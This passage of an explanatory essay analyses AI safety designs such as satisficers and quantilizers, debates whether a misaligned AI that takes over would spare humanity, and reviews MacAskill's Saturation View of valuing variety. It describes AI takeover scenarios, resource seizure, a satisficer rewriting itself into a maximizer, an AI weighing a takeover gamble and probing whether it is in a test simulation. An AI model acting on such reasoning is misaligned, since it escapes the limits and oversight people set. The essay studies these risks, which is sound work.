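A satisficer with a threshold of 95 per cent can stop when it finds a plan with at least that chance of producing the million paperclips, without trying to raise the chance from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. But suppose that running one factory for a month has a 97 per cent chance of success, and seizing every steel mill in the world has a 99.99 per cent chance. Both plans meet the threshold, so the satisficer could choose either. Danaher reports Bostrom's objection that an AI with a 95 per cent threshold might not reach it in a way that people would find natural.

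*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) models a satisficer that chooses at random among the acceptable outcomes. In one example, three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and anything worth at least 3 is acceptable. Two of the outcomes are grouped as a pair. The satisficer always picks from the pair in two of the six possible orders, and does so half the time in the other four. Overall it picks from the pair two-thirds of the time, the same as if it ignored the values. So if most of the acceptable plans involve seizing resources, a satisficer of this kind will probably seize them.

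*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents that try to make an expected value equal to a target. If the target were a 95 per cent chance of success, a plan with a 99.99 per cent chance would no longer qualify. But the AI could still seize the steel mills and then deliberately leave a 5 per cent chance of failure.

Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer able to rewrite its own program may turn itself into a maximizer. Because a maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected score, becoming one can be an easy way for a satisficer to reach its threshold.

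A commenter on the post illustrates this with a game show. The contestant, Sally, is content with any choice that gives her an expected value of at least 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she can refuse and get 10 instead. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she turns herself into a maximizer before the toss, she will hold out for the 10, which raises her expected value to 9 and meets the threshold.

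Other commenters object that a satisficer already above its threshold has no need to become a maximizer, and that Sally could choose her whole strategy in advance without rewriting herself. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless very well-written rules prevent the change. His argument doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it shows only that becoming a maximizer is often acceptable to a satisficer, and other acceptable options may be just as easy.

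One commenter suggests that several thresholds would be safer than one, since an AI that maximized one good might miss its threshold for another. Armstrong replies that the thresholds can be combined. If the amounts of two goods are *U*₁ and *U*₂ and the thresholds are *N*₁ and *N*₂, the AI can apply a single threshold of zero to the expected value of

min(*U*₁ − *N*₁, *U*₂ − *N*₂).

This is a stricter test than two separate thresholds. If both thresholds are 4, the earlier coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) meets each on average, but it fails the combined test because the minimum is always −4. The combined test protects balance better, but the AI may still be able to pass it by becoming a maximizer of that minimum.

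The commenter answers that people care about hundreds or thousands of things, and that the more of them the list includes, the harder it is to satisfy the list while ruining something that isn't on it. The argument is plausible if the goods depend on each other, as health depends on clean water. It is less reassuring if the AI can meet the thresholds with counterfeits, since a counterfeit may not depend on any of the other goods.

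### Choosing from ordinary plans

*Quantilizers* limit the search by starting from what people would ordinarily do. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes this design by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. The designer starts with a *base distribution*, which gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks from it at random. A 0.01-quantilizer therefore picks from the highest-scoring 1 per cent of ordinary behaviour. If the goal is to reduce cancer rates, raising the rate of another fatal disease might achieve it, but a quantilizer is unlikely to choose this if people almost never would.

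A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so its expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of acting from the base distribution. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the limit on expected harm is 100 times. This holds even for harms the designer never thought of. Ryan Carey adds in *When to use quantilization* (2019) that no other rule achieves a higher expected score under the same limit on how much likelier an action can become.

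Suppose a quantilizer chooses among the plans people might make for producing a million paperclips. The plans' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but one plan in a million involves seizing every steel mill, and that plan scores highest.

| Fraction *q* | Average chance of success | Chance of seizing the mills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitating people) | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 in 100,000 |
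| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | almost 1 | certain |

Most of the improvement comes from moving to the top tenth. Each further tenfold cut in *q* adds less to the chance of success and multiplies the risk by ten. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering *q* will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

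A quantilizer also rarely picks an unusually good plan. If one plan in a million would cure a disease, a 0.01-quantilizer picks it at most once in 10,000 tries. MIRI says that avoiding unconventional strategies reduces the benefits of advanced AI as well as the risks. *Quantilization*, an online reference entry, describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

The guarantee also depends on the quality of the base distribution. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyses a small model with five possible outputs, one of which has a base probability of 0.5. When a flawed measure favours that output, drawing several outputs at random and keeping the highest-scoring one lowers the true reward, and drawing more lowers it further. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 would choose that output every time. The limit on harm would still hold, but it would allow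 up to twice the harm of a base distribution that is already harmful.

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. The factor of 1/*q* applies to every decision, so ten decisions with *q* = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely as in the base distribution. Applying the rule once to the whole sequence lowers the factor to 10, but the AI must then decide in advance how to respond to whatever happens.

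A quantilizer has less reason than a satisficer to build a maximizer. MIRI explains that a maximizer may be very good at reaching a threshold, but a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to one if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer still has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. Whether it builds a maximizer depends on which actions are ordinary under the base distribution. Few people running a paperclip factory would write a maximizing program, but people in a software laboratory might do so routinely.

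## An AI with a slight concern for human survival

Ceilings, thresholds and quantilizers work only if a designer succeeds in building them into the AI. A more modest hope is that an AI with the wrong goals would spare humanity anyway, because it also cares about people a little and could keep them alive while giving up almost none of its other goals. Writers on AI safety have argued about this for several years, and much of their disagreement depends on how the AI combines a slight concern with its other goals.

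### What sparing people would cost

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), MIRI president Nate Soares describes an AI that does not care about people at all. It could burn living things for fuel. It could also surround the Sun with energy collectors, which would leave Earth to freeze. It could take the rest of the solar system without giving up Earth. Soares also thinks the AI would find it easier to kill people than to watch them forever, since people who have built one superintelligence might build a rival.

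Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in a comment that the AI would gain very little by killing everyone. He guessed that doing so would increase its resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, and that keeping Earth habitable would delay its expansion by roughly a month. With so little at stake, even a very weak preference for or against human survival would determine whether it spared people. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that people would pay much more than that to preserve the environment or help aliens.

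Yudkowsky calculates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output. An AI that left a gap in its solar collectors for Earth would give up that fraction of the energy it could collect. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, which he won't give a stranger merely because he can afford it.

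Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the essay objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. One preferred a different comparison, in which Arnault takes over a company that earned its founder $77 a year, and the founder asks to keep that income as a pension. Yudkowsky's claim is narrower than his critics assumed. He argues that wealth alone gives an AI no reason to spare Earth, so the AI would spare it only if it also wanted to. Christiano agrees, but thinks a very slight desire to do so could be enough.

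### How much a slight concern buys

Suppose an AI has a main goal with a weight of 1 and a concern for people with a much smaller weight, *w*. How much people get depends on how readily the AI accepts more of one good in place of the other. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, *s*. If *s* is the same at all amounts, one more unit of a good has a value proportional to

weight / amount^(1/*s*).

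As a good becomes scarce, this value rises steeply if *s* is small but barely rises if *s* is large, in which case the AI will let the good dwindle.

Let *h* be the amount that goes to people and *g* the amount that goes to the main goal, with both taking the same resources per unit. At the best division, the last unit of each has the same value:

*w* / *h*^(1/*s*) = 1 / *g*^(1/*s*), so *h* / *g* = *w*^*s*.

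This formula covers several of the earlier rules. As *s* approaches zero, the rule approaches the minimum. At *s* = 1 it is the sum of weighted logarithms, and as *s* grows without limit it approaches the weighted sum.

The table uses an invented weight of one millionth and takes the Sun's output as the budget. None of the writers in this dispute makes this calculation.

| Elasticity *s* | People's resources relative to the main goal's | Compared with Earth's present sunlight |
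|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One thousandth | 2.2 million times as much |
| 1 (weighted logarithms) | One millionth | 2,200 times as much |
| 1.56 | 4.5 ten-billionths | About the same |
| 2 | One trillionth | One 450th |
| No limit (weighted sum) | Nothing | Nothing |

Two people can agree that an AI gives humans a millionth of the weight and still disagree about whether Earth stays warm, because the outcome also depends on the elasticity of substitution, *s*. At that weight, Earth keeps its sunlight only if *s* is at most about 1.56. The weight would have to be at least about 1 in 47,000 at *s* = 2, and about 1 in 74 at *s* = 5. Under a weighted sum where all goods take the same resources per unit, even a weight of 0.99 leaves humans with nothing.

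The break-even elasticity also depends on whether the collectors could open and close as Earth moved along its orbit. If they couldn't, the AI would have to leave a whole ring uncovered. The ring would let through about 0.004% of the Sun's output, and the break-even elasticity would fall to about 0.73.

In an exchange with Soares reprinted in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* (2024), Christiano describes an agent's kindness in several ways: the share of its resources it would spend on helping weaker agents, the weight it gives that preference relative to others, and the fraction of it that would be kind if it were an economy of smaller agents. The share and the weight are nearly equal at *s* = 1, but at other values they can differ by many orders of magnitude. An AI that spends a millionth of its resources on people could easily leave Earth its sunlight,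 but it is much less certain to do so if it only gives the preference a millionth of the weight.

The rule also determines whether people benefit from the AI being wealthier. At any fixed elasticity, people receive a constant share of the AI's wealth, so they receive more as it grows. If the AI controlled a hundred billion stars like the Sun, the break-even elasticity would rise from 1.56 to about 3.4. Under a weighted sum, a unit of sunlight is worth the same to the main goal however many stars the AI has, so sparing Earth sets that goal back by the same amount even when the sunlight given up is a tiny fraction of the AI's wealth.

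### One unlimited goal among many limited ones

An AI may have some goals that can be fully satisfied and others that can't. Yudkowsky imagines that training produces a utility function "with a hundred pieces", and thinks that at least one piece would probably always reward a little more energy. An online supplement to his 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, develops the idea in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* People want only so much oxygen, but they may want to improve the world without limit, so the two desires together are never fully satisfied. By the same reasoning, an AI with many limited goals and one unlimited goal would try to use all the remaining resources in the universe. A limited goal can also become unlimited in practice if the AI is never certain that it has achieved the goal.

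That is right about the remaining resources, but it doesn't follow that the limited goals go unmet. A person with endless ambitions still breathes first, because breathing takes little effort and going without oxygen is disastrous. In the invented example below, the AI adds up its scores, and the limited goals are all-or-nothing.

| Goal | Points when fully met | Share of the Sun's output needed | Points per whole Sun's output |
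|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a record of human writing | One billionth | One quadrillionth | 1,000,000 |
| Keep people alive on a sunlit Earth | One millionth | 4.5 ten-billionths | 2,200 |
| Run as many computations as possible | No limit | All it can get | 1 |
| Reshape Mercury into a perfect cube | One millionth | One thousandth | 0.001 |

The AI keeps the record, leaves Earth its sunlight and uses everything else for computation. It never reshapes Mercury, although that goal is as limited as the other two and worth as many points as human survival. The same resources would earn a thousand times as many points from computation, and there is no limit to the points computation can earn.

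Here a slight concern saves people even though the AI adds up its goals and the main goal has constant returns. In the previous table, people got nothing under a weighted sum because each unit of resources spent on them was worth a millionth of a unit spent on the main goal. In the new example, the millionth is the value of human survival as a whole, and the AI can secure all of it with a much smaller fraction of its resources. Anyone who says that an AI cares about people "a millionth as much" therefore has to specify whether they mean the value per unit of resources or the total value.

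### When the other goals need Earth

The example assumes that the goals compete only for energy, which the AI can get elsewhere. The book's supplement compares the situation to that of chimpanzees. Many people care about chimpanzees and few wish them harm, but chimpanzees are endangered because people also want land and wood, and cut down the trees chimpanzees live in to get them.

Earth is in a similar position because the AI would start there. Even an AI that wants only a few solar systems would find Earth's materials the easiest to use first. It would then give up more by sparing people than by leaving a gap in the collectors, because it would have to move its industry elsewhere early or keep its waste from ruining the climate. Christiano considers damage from rapid industrialization a more important and plausible danger than the collectors.

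Whether a slight concern is enough also depends on the order of events. A LessWrong commenter distinguishes caring a little from caring enough, using the example of an AI that would pay a dollar for someone's survival. While Earth is intact, the AI can leave that person air and food at almost no cost. Once it has taken Earth apart, it would have to manufacture them and deliver them to an artificial habitat, which would cost far more than a dollar.

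Protecting people requires the largest sacrifice from an AI when it is competing with other AIs. A delay of a few days hardly changes what the AIs get between them, but it may greatly reduce what the slower one gets. Suppose that protecting people would use up one thousandth of an AI's final resources, and that the AI values human survival at only a millionth of those resources. It would then lose a thousand times as much as it gained by protecting them. Christiano thinks this kind of competition is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. He also expects that weaker AIs might kill many people because they lack a safer way to win.

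Soares's worry about a rival superintelligence is easier to answer. Carl Shulman, a researcher who largely agrees with Christiano, replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person. He estimates that the guards would use little energy compared with people's bodies. Guards would remove the threat without killing anyone, although people would live under permanent supervision.

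Christiano estimates around a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. Another commenter on Soares's post first estimated a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people if it took over, and later lowered this to about 20 per cent. These are rough guesses, and both commenters consider such a takeover terrible even if people survive it.

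### Something cheaper than people

So far we have assumed that the AI cares about living people on a living Earth. But it may care about something slightly different, and it would satisfy that concern using as few resources as possible. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone's body working. That is roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. In the first table, the AI with *s* = 2 would let Earth freeze but would still have nearly 500 times the energy needed to maintain everyone in some kind of storage.

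Whether the AI would replace Earth with storage for people depends on what its concern includes. An AI that values a sunlit Earth with people on it at a millionth of a point would save at most 0.45 billionths of a point by making the change. If it regards people in storage as even a thousandth worse than people on Earth, it would lose a billionth of a point, which is more than it would save. If it sees no difference, it would make the change. A slight concern can therefore outweigh a saving this small, but it protects only what it covers.

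In the reprinted exchange, Soares accepts that people might well enjoy their future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way, but he doubts that it would choose that way. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop until they understood friendship. The low price of satisfying their present preferences wouldn't lead him to do so, because the alternative costs the same. He expects that an AI would likewise prefer an improved version of humanity, and he does not count an "optimized" imitation as sparing us.

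The supplement's page *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* gives other ways a slight concern could go wrong. An AI might grant every wish that fits within a small energy budget, including somebody's wish for humanity's destruction. It might enforce the values of the 2020s forever, or count all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes. The page also argues that preferences distort one another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might make its own choices about what to remove. So an AI could have some human-like values without having all human values at a low weight.

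This is a real objection to the formula, which treats the concern for people as a separate good with its own amount. If the AI also has preferences about what people should be like, the terms overlap, and a preference worth more than a millionth of a point can outweigh the concern. Giving people a larger share of the resources wouldn't help, because the AI would spend that share on the version of humanity it prefers.

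Christiano replied that anyone trying to help creatures that can talk would normally ask them, and that most people would try a different plan if the creatures hated the first one. He argued that respecting others often includes respecting their independence, and he sees no need for a complete theory of what they would want after ideal reflection. Soares answered that people might agree to each step in a series of changes and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. He also said the exchange had made him somewhat more inclined to expect that a misaligned AI would keep people and alter them rather than kill them.

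Christiano's reply is more convincing about survival than about people living their own lives. "Do not kill them" is a simple preference, and people would express it clearly. Disagreements about what makes a life good are harder to notice in advance. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that someone who values only pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences both favour good health today, but would aim for very different lives if they had much more power to optimize. An AI may devote very few resources to people and still apply its full intelligence to redesigning them.

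They also disagree about whether an AI would care at all. Christiano reasons from humans, the only intelligent species available to study, and estimates that they would spend well over a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. He thinks messy preferences make some kindness more likely, because each of many loosely related preferences is another chance for it. Developers also train AIs to imitate people and to appear kind. He concedes that developers keep training AIs as they become more capable, whereas evolution shaped human kindness when people were much less capable. If kindness were a serious handicap in training, it would eventually disappear.

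If an AI has many loosely related preferences, some of them could be worse for people than indifference. One LessWrong commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth of its preferences devoted to kindness wouldn't have another trillionth devoted to enjoying its enemies' suffering. Christiano had explicitly set spite aside, since he was arguing only against the claim that an AI would be too indifferent to spare anyone. The question still matters because keeping people alive would take so few of the AI's resources that it could easily act on any slight preference about them, including a cruel one.

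### Paying the AI to spare people

An AI might also spare people because somebody offers it something in return. The simplest version is trade with humans, which Yudkowsky also addresses. The principle of *comparative advantage* shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In his example, each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and trade reduces the labour this takes from 26 hours to 25 in the more productive country and from 50 to 45 in the other. But the principle assumes that both countries continue to exist. It doesn't show that people can produce more value for an AI with Earth's sunlight than the AI could produce by taking it. Horses could still work after the car was invented, but their owners sent many of them to slaughter.

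Christiano suggests a buyer with more to offer. In some possible futures, humans keep control and become very rich. They could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly by spending real resources on those AIs' goals. An AI that has just won would have to consider that it might be in such a simulation. Let *p* be the probability it gives to this and *r* the reward, as a fraction of the Sun's output. Sparing Earth is worthwhile if

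*p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × 0.00000000045.

If the reward is a thousandth of the Sun's output, the AI only needs to think its chance of being in a simulation is more than about 1 in 2.2 million.

The offer works only if the AI can't easily tell the simulation from reality. If it could, it would spare Earth in the simulation and take the sunlight in reality. The most it can gain by finding out is the resources it would give up by sparing Earth, so it has no reason to investigate if that would use more than it could gain. But all the sunlight that reaches Earth could power a great deal of investigation. The offer also depends on humans keeping control in enough possible futures to provide the reward, so it cannot replace the work of making AI safe.

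Other powerful civilizations might also influence the AI. A LessWrong commenter suggests that they would be wary of dealing with an AI that had betrayed its creators, and that the AI might need millions of years to be sure no such civilizations exist. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he says this isn't what people are asking about when they ask why an AI would kill us.

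Humans can make more ordinary offers while they still control the resources. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends that developers consider satisfying an AI's unintended preferences if this takes few resources and the AI has not been caught behaving dangerously. Refusing would needlessly turn a cooperative AI into an adversary. The paper makes an exception where satisfying the preferences would make the AI much less useful or substantially risk giving it more ambitious goals. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill goes further and argues that developers should make superintelligent systems very averse to risk, pay them for their work and create institutions through which humans can make credible contracts with them.

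An AI's aversion to risk depends on how it values large amounts of resources. Suppose it can accept a guaranteed thousandth of all resources, or attempt a takeover that has an even chance of getting it everything or only a billionth. If its score is proportional to its resources, the takeover is worth about 0.5 and the guaranteed share 0.001, so it attempts the takeover. If its score is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, the takeover is worth −4.5 and the guaranteed share −3, so it accepts the guaranteed share. An AI with many modest goals and one unlimited goal would attempt the takeover, because the guaranteed share would satisfy the modest goals and leave only the unlimited one to gain from the rest.

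## A future valued for its variety

Earlier sections treated diminishing returns mostly as a way to make an objective safer, but diminishing returns may also be part of what is good. As Armstrong argued, people who fear a universe with twice the friendship and no fun do not have linear values. In *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026), a first draft, the philosopher Will MacAskill tries to build a similar idea into a theory of which possible worlds are better than others. The theory came out of his work with Christian Tarsney. MacAskill knows of no earlier formal theory of this kind that gives variety a value of its own.

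### Copies of the best life

MacAskill compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In *Variety*, everyone has a very good life, and the lives differ greatly. In *Homogeneity*, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. He thinks Variety is better, but almost all prominent theories accept two principles that together imply the opposite:

- **Pareto:** If two worlds contain the same people, and everyone is at least as well off in the first and someone is better off, the first is better.
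- **Anonymity:** If two worlds contain the same number of people at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Suppose Variety contains three people, with welfare levels of 8, 9 and 10. By Pareto, raising the first two to 10 without making their lives any more alike improves the world. The improved world has three people at 10, as does Homogeneity, so by Anonymity the two are equally good. Homogeneity is therefore better than the original Variety. The same argument works for any number of people.

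Nobody has yet had to choose between such worlds. But a civilization that could run minds on computers could search for the mind that yields the most welfare per unit of resources and copy it exactly. If only welfare levels count, no other use of those resources would be better. MacAskill calls this the *monoculture problem*.

Adding more goods to the objective does not ensure a varied future. Suppose a person's welfare is a weighted sum of the logarithms of their pleasure, knowledge and friendship. The best life with a given amount of resources then contains all three goods. But the formula still turns each life into a single number, and Pareto and Anonymity apply to those numbers. The optimizer would design one balanced life and repeat it as often as its resources allowed.

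A reader commenting on MacAskill's *The Saturation View*, a later post that answers critics, points out that if friendship is part of welfare, and friends have to differ from each other, the optimizer would have to copy whole communities rather than one person. The reader finds this much less troubling, since an improved Earth repeated many times is not obviously worse than a more varied universe.

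MacAskill accepts that variety has practical benefits, such as helping people learn and hedging against mistakes about what is valuable. He also thinks it matters in itself. Michelangelo's *David* seems worth more than any one of its replicas, and each further replica seems to add less. He believes most people who could live for an extremely long time would choose many different wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if they could never get bored.

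### How the theory rewards variety

By default, the theory evaluates experiences rather than whole lives. Each experience has a welfare level and a *type*, which covers its other qualities, such as whether it is visual and whether it involves joy or awe. The value of a world then takes four steps to calculate:

1. Arrange all possible types in a landscape, with similar types close together.
2. Work out the *intensity* at each point. An experience adds intensity at its own point in proportion to its welfare, less at nearby points, and none beyond a certain distance.
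3. Convert intensity into *illumination* with a concave function that approaches 1 but never reaches it.
4. Add up the illumination over the whole landscape.

Suffering has its own intensity and illumination, which the theory subtracts. In symbols, the value of a world is

∫ *C*(*s*) *φ*(*I*⁺(*s*)) d*s* − ∫ *C*(*s*) *φ*(*I*⁻(*s*)) d*s*.

Here *s* is a point in the landscape, *I*⁺ and *I*⁻ are the intensities of positive and negative welfare there, and *φ* is the concave function. *C*(*s*) is the most that the point can contribute. The total of *C* over the landscape is finite, which limits how good or bad a world can be.

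In an invented example, *φ*(*I*) = 1 − *e*^(−*I*) and there are four types, too far apart to affect each other. Each type can contribute at most 1. The table shows several ways to divide 8 units of welfare among them.

| Welfare in each type | Total welfare | Value of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 1.96 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 2.89 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 3.46 |

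A theory that only adds up welfare ranks all four worlds equally. When variety also counts, the even spread is worth more than three times as much as the monoculture. It would still be worth more than the monoculture if the last three types yielded only a fortieth as much welfare for the same resources.

The proof about Homogeneity now fails at its second step. Raising everyone's welfare to 10 still improves the world, as long as the types of their experiences stay the same. But replacing those people with copies of one person loses variety, so Anonymity no longer holds. MacAskill keeps versions of both principles for worlds that contain the same types.

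### What an optimizer would build

This is saturating aggregation applied to types of experience instead of goods, and how well it works as an objective depends on how many resources the optimizer has. Suppose one of the four types yields 1.1 units of welfare per unit of resources, and the others yield 1. An optimizer with 8 units of resources puts 1.93 into the most efficient type and 2.02 into each of the others. An optimizer with only 0.08 units puts everything into the most efficient type. The curve is almost straight near zero, so with few resources the theory is close to a weighted sum, which is also maximized by putting everything into the most efficient type.

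MacAskill wants the nearly straight part of the curve to be long, because he thinks that adding up welfare is about right in ordinary situations. One function he suggests is

*φ*(*I*) = *I* / (1 + *I*^*k*)^(1/*k*).

With *k* = 10, this function stays within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line until it is halfway to its ceiling. An optimizer using it would take one type to 62 per cent of its ceiling before putting any resources into an unrelated type that was 1 per cent less efficient. Forethought's draft also considers that getting halfway might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies. An AI limited to the resources of one planet might then produce nothing except copies, the outcome MacAskill set out to avoid. He accepts part of this, since he thinks a second copy of a blissful experience should add almost as much value as the first.

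Similar reasoning applies to an AI that controls only a small part of a large world. Nothing it does changes the intensity of any type by much, so each type has a nearly fixed value per unit of welfare, which depends on how much of that type already exists. The AI would therefore put everything into the type that offered the most value for its resources. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove the more general result that, under certain circumstances, many theories that do not simply add up value have the same implications as one that does. Many AIs acting separately might all choose the same type. MacAskill describes a similar risk among beings who each try to live the best possible life and end up living the same one. If they all value variety, they may need to coordinate to get it.

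An optimizer with far greater resources would spread them widely, but the result might not appeal to many people. MacAskill says that a future full of joyful and diverse lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all those lives were based on human ones. The optimizer would also produce alien and artificial kinds of experience that no human has ever had. The formula gives no special weight to people who already exist, so if simulated minds could have the same types of experience using fewer resources, the optimizer would gain by replacing people with them.

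It would also always have a reason to produce more, because illumination never quite reaches its ceiling. But the limit on value discourages reckless gambles. If an AI adds up welfare without limit, a tiny chance of a vast enough population outweighs any guaranteed outcome. Suppose instead that a guaranteed outcome has half of the greatest possible value under the Saturation View. A gamble that produces nothing if it fails is then worth taking only if its chance of success is greater than one half.

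### Who decides what counts as different?

The theory needs a distance between every pair of types. MacAskill considered a simpler approach in which exact copies add nothing and any difference makes an experience new. A blissful moment with another colour in the background would then be worth as much as the original. He rejected this because the best future would contain a huge number of lives that differed only in trivial details. Under the Saturation View, nearly identical experiences lie so close together that they share almost the same ceiling.

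That protection depends on the accuracy of the optimizer's map. Suppose a faulty map treats one experience with four different background colours as four unrelated types. Dividing 8 units of welfare among the colours then scores 3.46, as much as dividing it among four experiences that really differ. The optimizer would look for the change that takes the fewest resources while still counting as a new type, just as it looks for the smallest thing that counts as a friendship. Mistakes about distance also resemble wrong exchange rates, because they change the relative worth of experiences.

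The distance over which an experience adds intensity also matters. In the draft's simplified version, nine types form a 3-by-3 grid, and most experiences add intensity to their own square and all the adjoining ones. Endless copies of one experience can then add intensity to up to six squares, so a monoculture could approach two-thirds of the maximum value. MacAskill therefore prefers a much shorter distance and a landscape with at least trillions of trillions of types.

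In the full version, an experience that reaches more of the landscape can count for more than another with the same welfare. While intensities are low, an experience that reaches twice the area has roughly twice the value. An optimizer would favour far-reaching experiences unless the designer rescaled their effects, which the draft mentions as an option.

MacAskill leaves open whether the distances reflect any independent fact about similarity. For now, he treats them as mathematical structures chosen to produce a plausible theory. For example, he assumes that barely positive experiences can illuminate only a limited part of the landscape, partly because some experiences, such as creative insight, may not exist in a barely positive form. This assumption lets him avoid the *Repugnant Conclusion*, which is that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a population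 of excellent ones.

A commenter on *The Saturation View*, a copy of MacAskill's online post announcing the draft, calls this assumption an "ad hoc mathematical patch" and thinks barely positive lives could be just as diverse as excellent ones. A commenter on another copy argues there may be endlessly many complex experiences, so lives mixing great joy with slightly less suffering could add value without limit. The formula rules out unlimited value because the total of *C* is finite. But MacAskill accepts that enough of these mixed lives could be better than a population of excellent ones, and he doesn't find that repugnant.

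Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to the whole idea of a map. It argues that if theorists draw the map and adjust the distances to fit their own intuitions, the formula will give the results they want. Following John Stuart Mill, it holds that people find out which lives are worth living by trying different ones, so nobody can work out the answer in advance. The theory could still be right as an account of value, since there could be a correct map that nobody knows how to draw. The objection is stronger against giving an optimizer a fixed map, because the optimizer would assign no value to types that the designers had left out.

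### Suffering that hardly counts

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against the theory concerns suffering. If suffering saturates as joy does, each further unit of the same kind of suffering matters less. With the function 1 − *e*^(−*I*), the first unit of one kind of suffering lowers the world's value by 0.63. After 8 units, a ninth lowers it by 0.0002, about 1/3,000 as much, although the victim suffers just as much. An optimizer would then accept that ninth unit in exchange for 0.001 units of an entirely new kind of pleasure.

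A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *The Saturation View*, in which MacAskill replies to critics, suggests that the theory makes factory farming less bad than many people assume. The commenter reasons that human experiences may be more varied than animals' and so cover more of the landscape.

MacAskill responds by setting the limit on badness extremely high and letting suffering add up almost linearly until then. The problem would arise only with astronomical numbers of near-copies, where he thinks people's intuitions may be unreliable. This is reassuring about ordinary decisions, but a very powerful optimizer might create that many.

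If suffering instead adds up without limit, even a minuscule chance of vast enough suffering outweighs an otherwise certain utopia, and the theory again favours extreme choices based on tiny probabilities. MacAskill also argues that any theory that limits badness and ranks actions by expected value can favour risking vast suffering for a tiny benefit. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or to contain an enormous amount of suffering. An action would add one barely positive life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it is not. If the existing suffering is close enough to the limit, the trillion lives lower the score by less than the one life would raise it, so the action has a positive expected value.

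The symmetrical version also makes a variety of tortures worse than the same torture repeated. MacAskill has only a weak intuition that this is right. He says the theory could instead treat all negative experiences as a single type, which would make their variety irrelevant. But if that type had a limit, additional suffering would still count for less as the total grew.

### Distant lives and unshared intuitions

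Under the Saturation View, the value of creating a happy life depends on who else exists. If enough similar lives exist on distant planets, another one on Earth adds almost nothing. A commenter on *The Saturation View* objects that people probably can't find out what distant aliens experience, yet those experiences could radically change how much human actions matter.

MacAskill replies that other lives make a difference only if their experiences fall in the same part of the landscape. If the reach is short, such overlap is rare unless populations are very large, so most aliens and ancient Egyptians would be irrelevant. He thinks that if trillions of exact copies of an Egyptian society had already existed, that would be a good reason to create something new instead.

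This reply is less helpful if the universe is infinite. Every type of experience might then already exist infinitely many times, and no action could add any value. The draft acknowledges that we may well live in such a universe. It suggests using a number system with infinitely small quantities, so that one more good experience would still be an infinitely small improvement. An AI that used ordinary numbers and was unsure whether the universe was finite would act as if it were, because its choices could make a difference only in that case.

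Other critics don't think Homogeneity is worse than Variety. MacAskill reports an objection from Elliott Thornley that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes someone's life worse and nobody's life better. MacAskill answers that the claim that Variety is better is about the overall pattern of value, and that a strict Pareto principle would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature apart from their effects on welfare. He concedes that people who don't share the intuition probably won't find the theory persuasive.

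He also asks them to think about variety within a single life. If the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance, he argues, a preference for a varied life supports a preference for a varied universe. A commenter on *The Saturation View* would choose the more amazing of two experiences even if they had already had it, as long as they didn't remember it. Another says that people judge a life as a whole much more than they judge a universe that way. Both comments weaken the analogy, since much of the appeal of a varied life may come from memory and from how its parts fit together.

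Valuing variety can also conflict with equality. One critic imagines a billion people with equal, moderately good lives and some resources to spare. If their kind of life is already common, the theory might favour giving all the spare resources to one person who would live very differently. MacAskill accepts that this can happen, but points out that raising someone's welfare does not by itself create a new type. He prefers to evaluate experiences rather than whole lives, partly because evaluating whole lives would favour people with unusual lives over worse-off people with more typical ones.

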